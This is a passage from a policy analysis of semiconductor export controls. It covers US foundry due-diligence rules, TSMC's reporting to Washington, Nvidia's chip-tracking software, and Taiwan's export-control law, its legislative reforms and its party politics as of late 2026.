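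BIS initially approved 33 designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Google's parent company Alphabet, and two Taiwanese companies, MediaTek and Realtek. Nvidia's data-center GPUs exceed the performance limits, so they can't use the first route in the table. They can instead move between plants during production under a license exception for manufacturing. BIS restricted that exception to chips from approved or authorized designers.

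Smaller designers could become "authorized" without being on the list. They had to be headquartered in Taiwan or in one of two groups of countries that BIS trusts, have no parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, and give TSMC information to pass on to BIS. Singapore and Malaysia are in neither group. The status was meant to be temporary. Since April 13, 2026, a designer has needed to apply for approval to hold it, and it expires 180 days after the application.

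The transistor count used in the other two routes is an estimate. For each die in the package, the company multiplies the die's area *A* by the density *ρ*, which is the number of transistors that the manufacturing process can fit into a square millimeter. It then adds up the results:

T = ρ₁A₁ + ρ₂A₂ + …

Suppose a 7 nm process fits 90 million transistors into a square millimeter. A die of 200 square millimeters then counts as 18 billion transistors, which is under the general limit of 30 billion. A package with two of these dies counts as 36 billion, which is over the limit, though it would have passed under the old red flag. A die the size of the one in Nvidia's H100 would count as about 73 billion on this process. For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff.

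This estimate avoids much of the confidentiality problem, because TSMC knows the density of its own process and can measure a die without opening the customer's design file. The estimate reveals little about what a chip does, so some large chips that have nothing to do with AI will also fail, but it is hard for a customer to lie about. Even if Sophgo misdescribed a chip's performance, it could not have hidden the size of the die from TSMC, which made it.

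When a foundry sells bare dies, another company has to count what goes into the package. BIS initially trusted 24 companies to do this. At least eight are Taiwanese, including ASE, the chipmaker UMC and TSMC. Taiwan's packaging firms therefore already give the US government assurances about chips that other companies designed.

### What TSMC reports to Washington

The rule also requires limited production reporting. Every quarter, a foundry that makes restricted AI chips for authorized designers must send BIS each designer's name and address, the product names, the model numbers where known, and the quantity sold. The first report was due on May 31, 2025.

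Each report includes a vetting form. The questions cover whether the designer is a genuine business, whether it or anyone else in the transaction appears on a US screening list, and whether there are other warning signs, such as a shipping agent named as the final destination or a customer who seems to be paying too much. If an answer is worrying, TSMC has to investigate before going ahead.

These reports would be of little use for counting all AI chips, because they leave out approved designers. Under this provision, TSMC does not have to report its sales to Nvidia, AMD or Alphabet, which account for most of the AI chips it makes. BIS was trying to catch other companies like Sophgo, so it asked for information about customers it did not know well, though it reserved the right to require reporting for approved companies that raise security concerns. Adding Nvidia's chips would mean changing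 an American regulation, but TSMC already has a procedure for filing the reports.

BIS, which does not bear the burden itself, argues that it is small because only a few foundries can make such chips and they are best placed to check the rest of the supply chain. TSMC also has to worry about who will read the reports. In July 2026 Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked BIS for every quarterly report and vetting form that foundries had filed. She relied on a law that requires Commerce to give such information to certain committee leaders on request. A larger reporting scheme would let those leaders obtain much more of TSMC's commercial data.

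### Eighteen months of doubt about the rule

For a year and a half, it was unclear whether the Foundry Due Diligence Rule had any force. It required foundries to presume that a chip was restricted, but a separate regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, required licenses for restricted chips worldwide. The Biden administration had issued both rules in the same week. On May 13, 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and would replace it.

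Warren argued that this had accidentally removed the license requirement that the foundry rule depended on. On her reading, TSMC could again make advanced chips for an unvetted company in a third country. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, had testified that supplying a Chinese front company would still be illegal. She complained in her letter that he had not confirmed the worldwide requirement. The difference matters because a foundry usually learns that a customer is a front company only after the chips have shipped, and the worldwide requirement makes it check before then.

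A month earlier, on June 8, 2026, Republican Senator Jim Banks and Democratic Senator Andy Kim had asked BIS to address Chinese companies that order custom AI chips through subsidiaries abroad, according to Taipei Times' *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026). BIS had just confirmed that sending these subsidiaries finished chips, such as Nvidia's, required a license, but it had not addressed chips that a subsidiary designed itself and had TSMC make. The senators warned that this gap could "substantially undermine every other restriction" on China's access to computing power.

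Unlike Warren, Moolenaar, a Republican, was glad to see the AI Diffusion Rule go, but he too wanted BIS to confirm that the foundry rule remained in effect. He wrote on August 6 that, to the committee's knowledge, TSMC and other foundries had kept following the rule in the meantime, and that many companies in the industry already read it as still binding. This is the most useful evidence about that period, but it is secondhand and comes from a politician who wanted the rule enforced. It is still plausible, since TSMC already faced a possible $1 billion penalty and had little to gain from risking another.

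A BIS regulation that took effect on November 19, 2026 formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule but keeps the foundry rule's presumption. The foundry rule therefore remains in force as of December 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, the regulation also makes it stricter for some customers by narrowing the ways to overcome the presumption when the designer is neither approved nor authorized. The ways that remain depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent company is based.

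The change mostly affects designers in third countries. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), an article in a South Korean technology newspaper, describes a sharp cut to the "fast track" that let foundries process their orders through approved packaging companies. The aim is to stop Chinese firms from ordering chips through shell companies, and the article reports concern about the effect on Samsung's foundry and South Korean packagers. Taiwan's packaging companies have used the same route, so the change probably affects them too. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and could still revise the details.

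### How far down the chain companies can see

In its annual report for 2024, TSMC warned investors that its position in the supply chain limits what it can know about the products its chips go into and the people who use them. It said it could not fully guarantee that nobody would divert its chips. A company under investigation has a reason to say this, but BIS's own account of contracts and design files supports much of what TSMC said.

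TSMC can tell more about what a chip is for when it also packages the chip. In its CoWoS packaging, TSMC places high-bandwidth memory beside the processor, so it knows that it is making an AI chip or something similar. When it sells bare dies, it may never see the finished product. According to Moolenaar's letter, the dies for Sophgo left TSMC unpackaged. If TSMC had packaged them, it would have had a better chance of noticing what they were for, though it still would not have known who would use them.

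The foundry rule covers foundries and packaging companies but not the companies that build servers. Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron come under the ordinary controls on advanced chips and computers that contain them. Faisal reported that in early December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators that computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China. A server maker knows which company ordered the machines and where to send them, which TSMC usually doesn't know, but a dishonest buyer can resell them afterward.

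The November regulation gives server makers more to check because it requires licenses for advanced AI hardware going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Buyers headquartered in the United States can be exempt, but the company shipping the goods then has to file reports. If Foxconn sends servers from Taiwan to an American cloud company's data center in Malaysia, for example, Foxconn may have to file the reports.

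Server makers also have to consider who will use the machines remotely. US export controls previously let a data center abroad rent computing power to Chinese customers, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A supplier now needs a license if it knows that a data center will provide companies from China or other embargoed countries with more computing power than roughly 760 H100 chips can supply. A careful Taiwanese manufacturer will have to ask its customers about their own customers, which they may consider intrusive.

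### Nvidia's tracking software

Nvidia has started to impose a form of chip tracking by contract. On November 30, 2026, it announced that "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI computing power) outside the United States would have to run its Fleet Intelligence software. The software is free, and Nvidia said it would help combat "possible smuggling and diversion", according to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. Faisal adds that the software can track processors for US government audits.

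Nvidia had already required cloud companies in Southeast Asia to join a monitoring program to qualify as official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. It is also appointing a compliance chief who will report to Huang and the board, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*. The announcement came days before Huang appeared in the Senate. Congress was preparing to add the US Chip Security Act to the defense bill, so Nvidia had good reason to show that it could police its customers without a new law.

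The requirement is still modest. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia gave no starting date and that the tool covers 100,000 GPUs, about half a percent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's count. The same article cites CSET's estimate that the location is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is easily enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to tell which of two data centers in the same city has the chips.

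A bigger weakness is that the requirement works only on customers who want to stay on good terms with Nvidia. A neocloud that needs the next generation of GPUs has a strong reason to install the software, but a shell company that buys servers from a reseller and ships them to China does not.

The software needs nothing from TSMC's fabs, like other location checks that a chip designer can add on its own. Taiwan's government would have a say mainly if a Taiwanese neocloud objected or if the software broke Taiwanese data law.

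### Where Washington needs Taiwan's help

Some of this record supports the claim that American rules make Taipei's consent unnecessary. Washington has stopped TSMC from supplying certain customers, made it vet others and required it to report sales, all without a vote in Taiwan's legislature. Washington could probably also extend the quarterly reports to Nvidia's chips without one. American law may be enough for a scheme that relies on TSMC's own reports.

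American leverage over TSMC is not enough for a scheme that has to check whether the company's reports are true. An American official can ask to see the production records in Hsinchu, not just TSMC's summary of them, and the company would find it hard to refuse. If it did refuse, the official could not enter the building without Taipei's consent. Washington could threaten TSMC's supply of American machines, but that would also endanger the supply of chips to Nvidia and Apple, so the threat is too large to use over a disputed wafer count.

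The investigation of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that Washington suspects of violating export controls, shows how the work divides in practice. In May 2025, Commerce investigators asked Nvidia, an American company, for its records of sales to Megaspeed. The next month, BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement officials together inspected Megaspeed's site and interviewed its chief executive, according to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). An unannounced inspection of a Taiwanese server maker or warehouse would presumably need similar help from Taiwan.

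American pressure is also much weaker against small companies. TSMC obeys because it needs American machines and customers. A small trading company in Taipei with no assets in the United States may not care about a fine from BIS, and if BIS puts it on the Entity List, its owners can register another company. Only Taiwanese officers can open a crate at Taoyuan airport and stop the shipment before the plane leaves. The United States and Taiwan have had a legal assistance agreement since 2002, but they have no extradition treaty, so a Taiwanese smuggler who stays at home is mostly a matter for Taiwanese prosecutors.

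Taiwan could also make it harder for TSMC to obey American rules. The European Union has a "blocking statute" that forbids European companies from complying with certain American sanctions. Taiwan could in theory pass something similar, or classify detailed production data as a secret that companies may not send abroad. Washington's freedom to act in Taiwan therefore depends partly on Taiwan choosing not to object, though an open clash seems very unlikely because Taiwan relies on the United States for weapons and political support.

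The foundry rule relies on governments like Taiwan's. BIS says it trusts designers from Taiwan and the two country groups partly because those places belong to international export control arrangements, can control sensitive goods themselves or have other reasons to ensure compliance. If Taiwan stopped policing its own companies, BIS would have less reason to trust them.

American rules can also change quickly, as the doubt over the foundry rule showed. In September 2025 BIS published another regulation, extending its controls to affiliates of listed companies, which would have required foundries to look more closely at who owned their customers. BIS suspended it less than two months later, and *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (BIS, 2026) prolongs the suspension until January 10, 2027. A chip registry needs years of unbroken records, but one that depended entirely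 on American export rules could lose its legal basis whenever Washington changed its policy toward China.

Taiwan could give such a registry a second legal basis, and its customs officers and prosecutors could carry out the searches and seizures that American officials cannot. But they enforce Taiwanese law, so they have no grounds to act on a shipment that breaks only an American rule.

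## What does Taiwanese law control now, and what has Taipei promised Washington?

In November 2026, sending AI chips from Taiwan to China without permission was still not in itself a crime under Taiwanese law, although the United States had restricted such sales since 2022. The Ministry of Economic Affairs (MOEA) plans to criminalize it, in line with commitments in a trade agreement with Washington, and can do so without a vote in the Legislative Yuan. Counting chips at the factory would depend on the ministry's power over what happens inside a fab, which is much weaker than its broad powers over goods that leave the island.

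### How Article 13 works

Taiwan's main export control law is the Foreign Trade Act of 1993. Article 13 covers "strategic high-tech goods", which are broadly goods with both military and civilian uses. The official English text, the Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Foreign Trade Act* (2019), bans exporting these goods without a permit. Exporters must also declare truthfully who will use the goods and for what, and need permission to change either.

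The act does not name the goods. The MOEA announces which goods count and which places are "restricted regions", and the penalty depends on both:

- Sending listed goods to a restricted region without a permit is a crime under Article 27, with up to five years in prison, a fine of up to NT$3 million (about $92,500), or both.
- Sending listed goods anywhere else without a permit is only an administrative offense under Article 27-2. The trade authority can fine the exporter between NT$60,000 and NT$3 million, or suspend or cancel its right to trade.

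Taiwan bases its export control list, according to BIS's *Taiwan Export Control Information*, on the guidelines of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their controls on arms and dual-use goods, and of three similar groups, though it belongs to none of them. In 2009 it adopted the European Union's list of dual-use goods. Since 2004, a "catch-all" rule has strengthened checks on suspicious buyers and uses. The MOEA revises its lists every year after publishing the changes for a 60-day preview, an official told the Taipei Times in November 2025.

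A control list that follows Wassenaar does not automatically include Washington's performance limits for AI chips, because Washington set those limits on its own. When a legislator complained in June 2026 that Taiwan barely controlled chip exports to China, Economy Minister Kung Ming-hsin answered that Taiwan was following Wassenaar's rules, according to SETN's *鍾佳濱痛斥台灣晶片出口中國未管制* (2026).

### Why the list missed the chips

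Taiwan treats China as a restricted region for only 12 categories of wafer-making equipment, such as machines for chemical-mechanical polishing. For other restricted regions, the list runs to more than 10,000 items, as Chung Chia-pin, a legislator from the governing DPP, pointed out in the Central News Agency's *立委籲修法加嚴晶片輸中* (2026). A Taiwanese company that sells a polishing machine of this kind to a Chinese fab without a permit risks criminal prosecution. If it sends the same fab Nvidia's best GPUs, it faces only administrative penalties under the Foreign Trade Act, which are a fine or the suspension or loss of its right to trade.

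The gap results from a political choice made in 2012. Newtalk's *綠委偕民團再批經部未處理晶片走私制度漏洞* (2026) reports the history that Chung and Lai Chung-chiang, who leads a civic group called the Economic Democracy Union, gave at a press conference. In 2002, a DPP government made China a restricted region for strategic high-tech goods in general. In 2012, a Kuomintang (KMT) government narrowed the restriction to the 12 categories by administrative order. Lai says the trade chief at the time did this for the sake of a services trade agreement with China. The change itself is not in dispute, but this account of the motive comes from a critic.

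The DPP has held the presidency since 2016 and left the order in place. Lai blames four successive heads of the trade authority for this, all of whom served under DPP governments. The group also recalls that in 2021 the Washington Post reported that TSMC chips were in a Chinese supercomputer used to simulate missiles. The economy minister at the time responded by offering companies compliance training. Lai thinks people keep smuggling chips because the penalty is too small, and one server with eight Nvidia data-center GPUs does cost several times the maximum fine.

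### Listing Huawei and SMIC

Taipei restricted some of the buyers before it turned to the chips themselves. On June 10, 2025, the MOEA added 601 organizations, including Huawei and SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, to its list of entities that need special scrutiny. Taiwanese companies now need a permit to export controlled items to any of them, according to MLex's *Taiwan includes Huawei, SMIC on strategic high-tech export-control list* (2025). The ministry added another 145 entities in June 2026, according to Global Trade Alert's *Chinese Taipei* (2026).

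Washington had told Taipei for years that Huawei was helping the Chinese military, and the listing put that conclusion into Taiwanese law. The practical effect is smaller because American rules already barred TSMC from supplying Huawei. The change mattered most for Taiwanese companies with less to fear from Washington. A list of names also misses orders placed through other companies, as in the Sophgo case.

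### The servers in Keelung

On May 20, 2026, coast guard investigators in the port city of Keelung uncovered a suspected attempt to smuggle advanced Super Micro AI servers to China, according to *防戰略性高科技貨品繞道出口* (2026) in the Epoch Times' Taiwan edition. The arrests that month were Taiwan's first known detentions of alleged chip smugglers. Taipei Times' *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China to align* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report, adds that the authorities suspected the defendants had already sent at least one batch of servers to Hong Kong via Japan. The official press release mentioned neither Japan nor the earlier batch. By November, Keelung prosecutors had indicted eight people, according to *立院公聽會討論修貿易法* (2026) from the public broadcaster PTS.

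The authorities detained the suspects for falsifying documents because they could not charge them with the export itself. According to Bloomberg, officials can generally warn a seller that a shipment may break American rules, but they need a violation of some other local law to bring a case in a Taiwanese court. Prosecutors can therefore charge a smuggler who lies on a customs form about the contents or the buyer, but they may have no case if the forms are accurate or the false statement was made in Japan.

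American prosecutors do not have this difficulty. In their own case in New York, they charged a Super Micro director, a senior executive in Taiwan and a contractor with conspiring to evade export controls by sending servers with Nvidia chips to China. As of June 2026, the Taiwanese authorities had not accused any company of wrongdoing.

In the Keelung case, the coast guard found the servers at the port without any location check or chip registry. A registry would have helped with the batch that had already gone through Japan, because someone would eventually have noticed that the chips were not at their declared location. Even then, prosecutors could not have brought an export charge under Taiwanese law.

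### What Taiwan promised in the trade agreement

Taiwan's promise to close the gap came out of tariff negotiations with the United States. The two sides signed a memorandum of understanding on investment and trade on January 15, 2026, and the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade (ART) in February. They have no diplomatic relations, so the signatories are the offices that stand in for embassies, the American Institute in Taiwan (AIT) and the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office (TECRO).

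The United States set its tariff on Taiwanese goods at 15 percent. The rate is "non-cumulative", meaning it is not added to the ordinary duty. BowerGroupAsia's *US, Taiwan Sign Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* adds that Taiwan secured exemptions for 2,072 categories of goods, 1,811 of them industrial, and favorable treatment under Section 232, the law that allows tariffs on national security grounds. In exchange, Taiwan agreed to lower its own trade barriers, buy American goods and support large investments in the United States.

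Taipei also accepted security commitments. The preamble to AIT and TECRO's *Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* states an intention "to increase bilateral alignment on economic and security matters". Under Article 5.1, if Washington restricts imports of a third country's goods for security reasons and notifies Taipei, Taiwan is to restrict the same goods through "measures having equivalent restrictive effect", in accordance with its own law and for the territories both sides agree on. Article 5.2 covers export controls. Global Taiwan Institute's *What's in the New US-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2026) judges that the agreement goes further than the export controls and investment screening Taiwan already had.

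Describing the export commitments in November, William Liu, who heads the MOEA's trade administration, spoke of "additional regulatory measures" to keep advanced semiconductors and related equipment away from countries of concern. PTS reports that the ministry also has in mind export rules consistent with American ones and effective enforcement. Kung said in October that some of Taiwan's controls would "correspond to American ones" because of the commitments in the ART, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*.

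It is less certain how closely Taiwan's rules would match America's. One of Bloomberg's unnamed sources said in June that Taiwan had agreed to follow the American approach "directionally" and would probably restrict chips above some level of processing power, but had not decided how far to go. *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (Chuang, 2026) reported in November that the ministry planned to align local rules with the FDPR, the American rule on foreign-made chips. If it does, Taiwanese customs officers could stop some shipments that today break only American law.

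The legislature does not appear to have approved the ART by early December 2026. BowerGroupAsia expected the Executive Yuan to submit both the agreement and the January memorandum for approval, and expected Taiwan to lower its tariffs on American goods only after they were approved. Article 7 of the Foreign Trade Act also generally requires trade agreements to go to the legislature, and any part that requires a new or amended law takes effect only after the legislature has passed it.

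This matters less for chips than it might seem, because the MOEA can already add goods to its list, whether or not the ART ever takes effect. The agreement gives the ministry a reason to use that power, since Washington could presumably raise tariffs if Taipei broke its promise. One clause makes that threat explicit in a different case. If Taiwan signs a digital trade agreement with China or another "covered nation", the United States may end the ART and restore the old tariff rate.

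### Changing the list or changing the law

Two reforms were under discussion by the autumn of 2026. Kung confirmed the ministry's plan to Bloomberg in October. The MOEA would add AI servers and advanced chips to the list of controlled goods, and sending them to China without a permit would become a crime under the existing act. He gave no date, according to the Liberty Times' *台灣出手了！龔明鑫證實* (2026). On June 17 Kung had said that work on legal changes had begun but needed agreement from the security agencies, the science council and the finance ministry, among others, as TechNews reported in *AI 晶片輸中管制加嚴* (2026). Two weeks later he promised to review the 12 categories and extend them if necessary.

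DPP legislators proposed a new Article 13-2 for the Foreign Trade Act. It would put specified integrated circuits, key wafer materials, components and manufacturing equipment under statutory control. It would raise the penalties, cover goods that reach China through a third country or territory, and require the authorities to confiscate illegal gains.

| | Law in November 2026 | The MOEA's plan | Article 13-2 |
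|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled for China | 12 categories of wafer-making equipment | AI servers and advanced chips as well | Specified chips, materials, components and equipment |
| Longest prison term for sending AI chips to China without a permit | None | 5 years | 10 years |
| Fine | Administrative, up to NT$3 million | Criminal, up to NT$3 million | NT$5 million to NT$10 million |
| Rerouting through a third place | No separate rule | No separate rule | Covered explicitly |
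| Vote in the legislature | – | Not needed | Needed |

The figures for Article 13-2 come from Sputnik's *台灣討論擴大先進半導體對中國大陸出口管制* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but it attributes its account to Taiwanese media, including the United Daily News, a major newspaper. PTS confirms the rest of the bill, including the heavier penalties, but gives no figures. Sputnik's figures are therefore probably right for the draft, though legislators often change them before a bill passes.

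The bill's rule on rerouting changes current law more than its longer prison terms do. Suppose the ministry lists AI servers, and a company then ships a batch to Osaka, which is not a restricted destination for those goods, and declares a Japanese firm as the user. If the servers continue to Hong Kong and the mainland, prosecutors have to show that the exporter lied about the end user or intended China all along. Existing regulations help them somewhat, since Chung notes that a shipment to an unrestricted place can count as an illegal export to a restricted one if it does not meet certain conditions. Article 13-2 would settle the point by applying the same penalties to transshipment and resale. In July 2026 the legislature's legal bureau also addressed rerouting and recommended that controls apply at an earlier stage.

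### The hearing on November 2

The Legislative Yuan's economics committee held a public hearing on the bill on November 2, 2026. Lin Ching-fu, a law professor at National Tsing Hua University, argued that the MOEA could achieve the aims of Article 13-2 by announcing a separate list of high-tech goods for China. Other scholars agreed that Article 13 already gives the ministry enough authority, and that a list officials can change quickly suits chips better than a statute. Wang Guo-chen of the Chung-Hua Institution for Economic Research, a think tank in Taipei, wanted rules that respond faster to events because the supply chain is changing faster and faster.

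Speed is a good reason to set the processing threshold in a ministry list rather than in law. Washington has revised its limits on AI chips several times since 2022, and if Taiwan wrote a threshold into law, the legislature would have to vote again after each revision. The ministry usually previews a draft list for only 60 days, so one published in early December 2026 could take effect in early February 2027.

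However, an announcement is just as easy to undo. The 12 categories exist because one government reversed another's policy by order. Taipei also restricted AI chip exports to South Africa in 2025, during a dispute over the location of its representative office there, and dropped the restriction two days later. Foreign Minister Lin Chia-lung said soon after that Taiwan did not want to turn semiconductors into a weapon. A future government that wanted warmer relations with Beijing could take AI chips off the list on its own, but it would need a majority in the legislature if they were in the statute.

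In June, Chung made a related argument for his bill, saying that an explicit rule in the act would prod officials after years of inaction. Such criticism is unusual from a member of the governing party, and the ministry's record supports it. Stricter penalties also need a statute, because an announcement cannot raise the five-year maximum in Article 27. In response to the proposal, the trade administration said that the existing act already lets it announce controlled goods and regions and that it was studying a wider list, but that it would respect the legislature's decision. The ministry could list the chips first and leave the penalties to the legislature.

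Opponents of the ministry's plan might try to force a legislative vote anyway. Under Article 5 of the act, a security-based control on trade with a specific country or territory needs the Executive Yuan's approval, and the government must submit it to the legislature for ratification within a month. A ban on selling AI chips to China alone looks somewhat like such a control. But the ministry has used Article 13 since at least 2012 to decide which goods to control for China, so a challenge based on Article 5 would probably fail.

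Industry has more to lose from either reform than from the listing of Huawei, because both reforms would cover every customer in China. When news of the plan broke on June 10, shares in the server makers Gigabyte and Asustek fell by as much as 3.2 and 4.4 percent, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China to align* (2026). Kung acknowledged in July that wider controls would affect companies' interests. But American law already forbids the unlicensed sales that Taiwan would ban, so a company that complies with it would lose little business. Its main new burden would be applying for Taiwanese permits and checking more carefully who its buyers are.

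### Beijing's reaction

On October 28, before the hearing, a spokesperson for China's Taiwan Affairs Office said that those who try to suppress the mainland's high-tech companies are the real source of risk in the global semiconductor supply chain. The spokesperson also called on companies on both sides of the strait to work together. Beijing had been harsher a year earlier, after Taiwan listed Huawei and SMIC. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson accused the DPP authorities of "kneeling and ingratiating themselves with the US" and said that this would only hurt Taiwan.

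Neither statement, as reported, announced a countermeasure. The October one seems aimed at Taiwanese companies as much as at the government, since many of them have factories and customers in China and could lobby against the controls. Beijing may respond more strongly once a rule is in force. It had little reason to use its leverage against a plan without a date, and as of early December 2026 the ministry does not appear to have published the new list, and the legislature does not appear to have voted on Article 13-2.

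### What the ministry could order a foundry to do

Listing AI chips would create a paper trail under Taiwanese law. The Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Regulations Governing the Export and Import of Strategic High-tech Commodities* (2023) require exporters of listed goods to obtain an assurance about the end use, keep their documents for five years, and answer the authorities' questions about the "eventual movement" of the goods. A task force from several agencies verifies where goods went and for what purpose. This modest form of chip tracking could cover Nvidia's chips, which TSMC's quarterly reports to Washington leave out.

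The records would have less detail than a chip registry needs. Exporters with an approved internal compliance program can get a three-year permit that covers many countries, buyers and end users, and the ministry can waive the permit for shipments to the United States and Japan. TSMC and the large server makers are the most likely to qualify. The biggest exporters might therefore tell the ministry the least about any single shipment, though they would still have to keep the documents.

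A more basic limit is that these duties fall on the exporter, which is often not the foundry. Suppose TSMC makes and packages a GPU, and Quanta builds it into a server in Taiwan and ships the server to Texas. Quanta is the exporter, and Article 13 imposes no duties on TSMC because everything before the customs declaration took place between companies inside Taiwan. The rules are stricter for some imported goods. A company that brings in listed goods under an official import certificate needs permission to change the declared user and must pass the conditions on to any buyer in Taiwan.

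No Taiwanese official appears to have proposed using the act for factory-based tracking. How far the act could extend therefore depends on how its text is read, and neither the ministry nor a court seems to have tested that text on AI chips.

**Recording identities.** The ministry could probably require exporters to include each chip's identity in a permit application, since it decides what documents an application must contain. Exporters could meet the requirement with lists from Nvidia. An order to build a cryptographic key into every chip would be harder to justify. The act lets the ministry regulate "source identification codes" on exported goods and forbids exporters to omit a required code. But these provisions appear beside others on trademarks and labels of origin, so their purpose is presumably to stop counterfeits. The ministry might still apply them to AI chips, but a company could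 challenge that in the administrative courts.

**Reporting output.** Article 24 lets the trade authority ask any registered exporter, including TSMC, for documents or information about its business operations "for management purposes". The authority might therefore be able to obtain some production records in a particular investigation. A standing order to report wafer counts and yields every quarter goes well beyond that, because most of the information concerns dies that TSMC has not exported, including some it has thrown away. The penalties would also do little to enforce such an order. The maximum fine of NT$3 million is trivial for TSMC, and the alternative, suspending its exports for up to a year, would damage Taiwan so much that no minister could credibly threaten it.

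**Admitting inspectors.** Article 24 also allows inspections, but the wording ties them to a company's documents and information. Article 20-3 gives officials a clearer power to examine production. They can bring technical experts to check how a company made its goods, and the company may not refuse. This power applies only to declarations about the country of origin. Under Article 20-1, the MOEA supervises companies that foreign governments hire to inspect goods in Taiwan before shipment. An American or international body could conceivably use such a company to count finished chips. However, the article does not oblige TSMC to admit that company's inspectors, and a count before shipment would not show whether the fab had reported all the dies it made.

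Article 13-2, as the press has described it, would not change any of this. It covers which goods may be sent to China and how severely courts can punish violations, but it adds no duty to report production. The legislature could add that duty to the article or write a separate law.

The ART would affect such a law in two ways if it comes into force. Under Article 4.4, Taiwan may not make American companies buy, use or favor a particular technology in return for access to its market. Washington could therefore object if Taipei ordered Nvidia to put a specific tracking feature into the chips that TSMC makes for it. The same article protects American companies' production processes and source code from forced disclosure, except when regulators need source code for a specific investigation. This protection does not cover TSMC's own records, because TSMC is not an American company.

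Article 4.2 commits Taiwan to "the free transfer of data across trusted borders" for business purposes, which would make it harder for Taipei to stop TSMC from sending production data to Washington. Together, the two articles favor a scheme that the United States has asked for over one that Taiwan designs alone. In either case, a lasting duty to report output or admit inspectors would almost certainly need a new statute, which the DPP cannot pass without opposition votes.

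## Which parties and institutions could pass or block a scheme?

In January 2024 Lai Ching-te of the DPP won the presidency with about 40 percent of the vote, but his party won only 51 of the 113 seats in the Legislative Yuan. The KMT won 52, and two independents usually vote with it. The other eight went to the Taiwan People's Party (TPP), which Ko Wen-je, a former mayor of Taipei, founded in 2019.

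If every legislator votes, a bill needs 57 votes to pass.

| Who votes for the bill | Votes | Does it pass? |
|---|---|---|
| DPP | 51 | No |
| KMT and the two independents | 54 | No |
| DPP and TPP | 59 | Yes |
| KMT, the two independents and TPP | 62 | Yes |

The TPP holds 7 percent of the seats and decides any vote on which the two large parties disagree. Since 2024 it has usually sided with the KMT.

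### How the two sides block each other

Lai appoints the premier without needing the legislature's consent, so the DPP runs the ministries even though it keeps losing votes in the legislature. If the opposition passes a law that the cabinet (the Executive Yuan) dislikes, the cabinet can send it back with the president's approval. The cabinet must then accept the law if half of all legislators uphold it, according to JURIST's *Taiwan legislature passes parliamentary reform amid constitutional controversies* (2024). The opposition upheld a disputed law on the legislature's own powers this way, by 62 votes to 51.

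In December 2025 Premier Cho Jung-tai went further and refused to countersign a law on sharing tax revenue with local governments. A law cannot take effect without the premier's signature. The legislature can respond by voting the premier out, but the president may then dissolve the legislature and call new elections, so legislators would be risking their own seats.

The Constitutional Court would normally settle these disputes, and it struck down most of the 2024 law on the legislature's powers. Then the terms of seven of its 15 justices ended. The legislature twice rejected Lai's nominees to replace them, and it raised the number of justices needed to hear a case to ten, when only eight remained. In December 2025 five of those eight ruled that the new minimum was unconstitutional, but the opposition denied that five justices could issue a valid ruling. A lawsuit over a chip law could easily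 end in the same dispute over whether the court can rule.

In 2025, civic groups, with the DPP's support, tried to change the majority by recalling KMT legislators. The DPP needed a net gain of six seats, but voters in 24 districts kept their KMT legislators on July 26, and voters in seven more did so on August 23.

### What the November 2026 elections changed

The local elections of November 28, 2026 did not change the balance in the legislature, which voters will next elect in early 2028, together with the president. The KMT won 11 of the 22 mayoral and county races, the DPP won ten, up from the five it held before, and an independent won one. The DPP received 48.0 percent of the vote and the KMT 46.9 percent, according to Sondagio's *Taiwan local elections 2026 results* (2026). Courts are still recounting votes in two counties, and the DPP leads in one of them by 173 votes.

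Wu (2026), in *Taiwan's opposition keeps control of Taipei in local elections*, quotes the political scientist Chen Shihmin, who called the result a modest victory for the DPP that would unite the party behind Lai for 2028. David Sacks, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Taiwan’s Ruling Party Emerges Stronger From Local Elections* (2026), cautions against reading the results as a vote on relations with China, since local issues decided most races. He expects Lai to keep seeking closer ties with the United States and other democracies. If he is right, the ministry that would run a tracking scheme will have much the same political direction until at least May 2028.

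Several of the DPP's winners, such as Ho Hsin-chun, the new mayor of Taichung, were sitting legislators. They have to give up their seats, which the DPP will have to defend in by-elections. Even if it kept all of them, it would still have only 51 seats.

The TPP won none of the 22 races but increased its local councilors from 14 to 34, and the KMT needed its help in northern Taiwan. According to Sacks, the KMT must also persuade the TPP not to run its own presidential candidate in 2028, and the TPP will probably ask for more in return. That gives the TPP a reason not to help the DPP pass a major chip law before the election, though it might threaten to do so to bargain with the KMT.

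### How TSMC became a party issue

When TSMC celebrated the arrival of the first machines at its Arizona plant in December 2022, some KMT politicians were already warning that it would become an American company. In the 2024 election campaign, the parties argued more about whether TSMC had what it needed in Taiwan. The company had dropped a plan to expand in Longtan, in northern Taiwan, after residents objected to losing their land. The KMT's candidate, Hou Yu-ih, wanted to keep nuclear plants running to secure the island's electricity supply, while the DPP was closing them.

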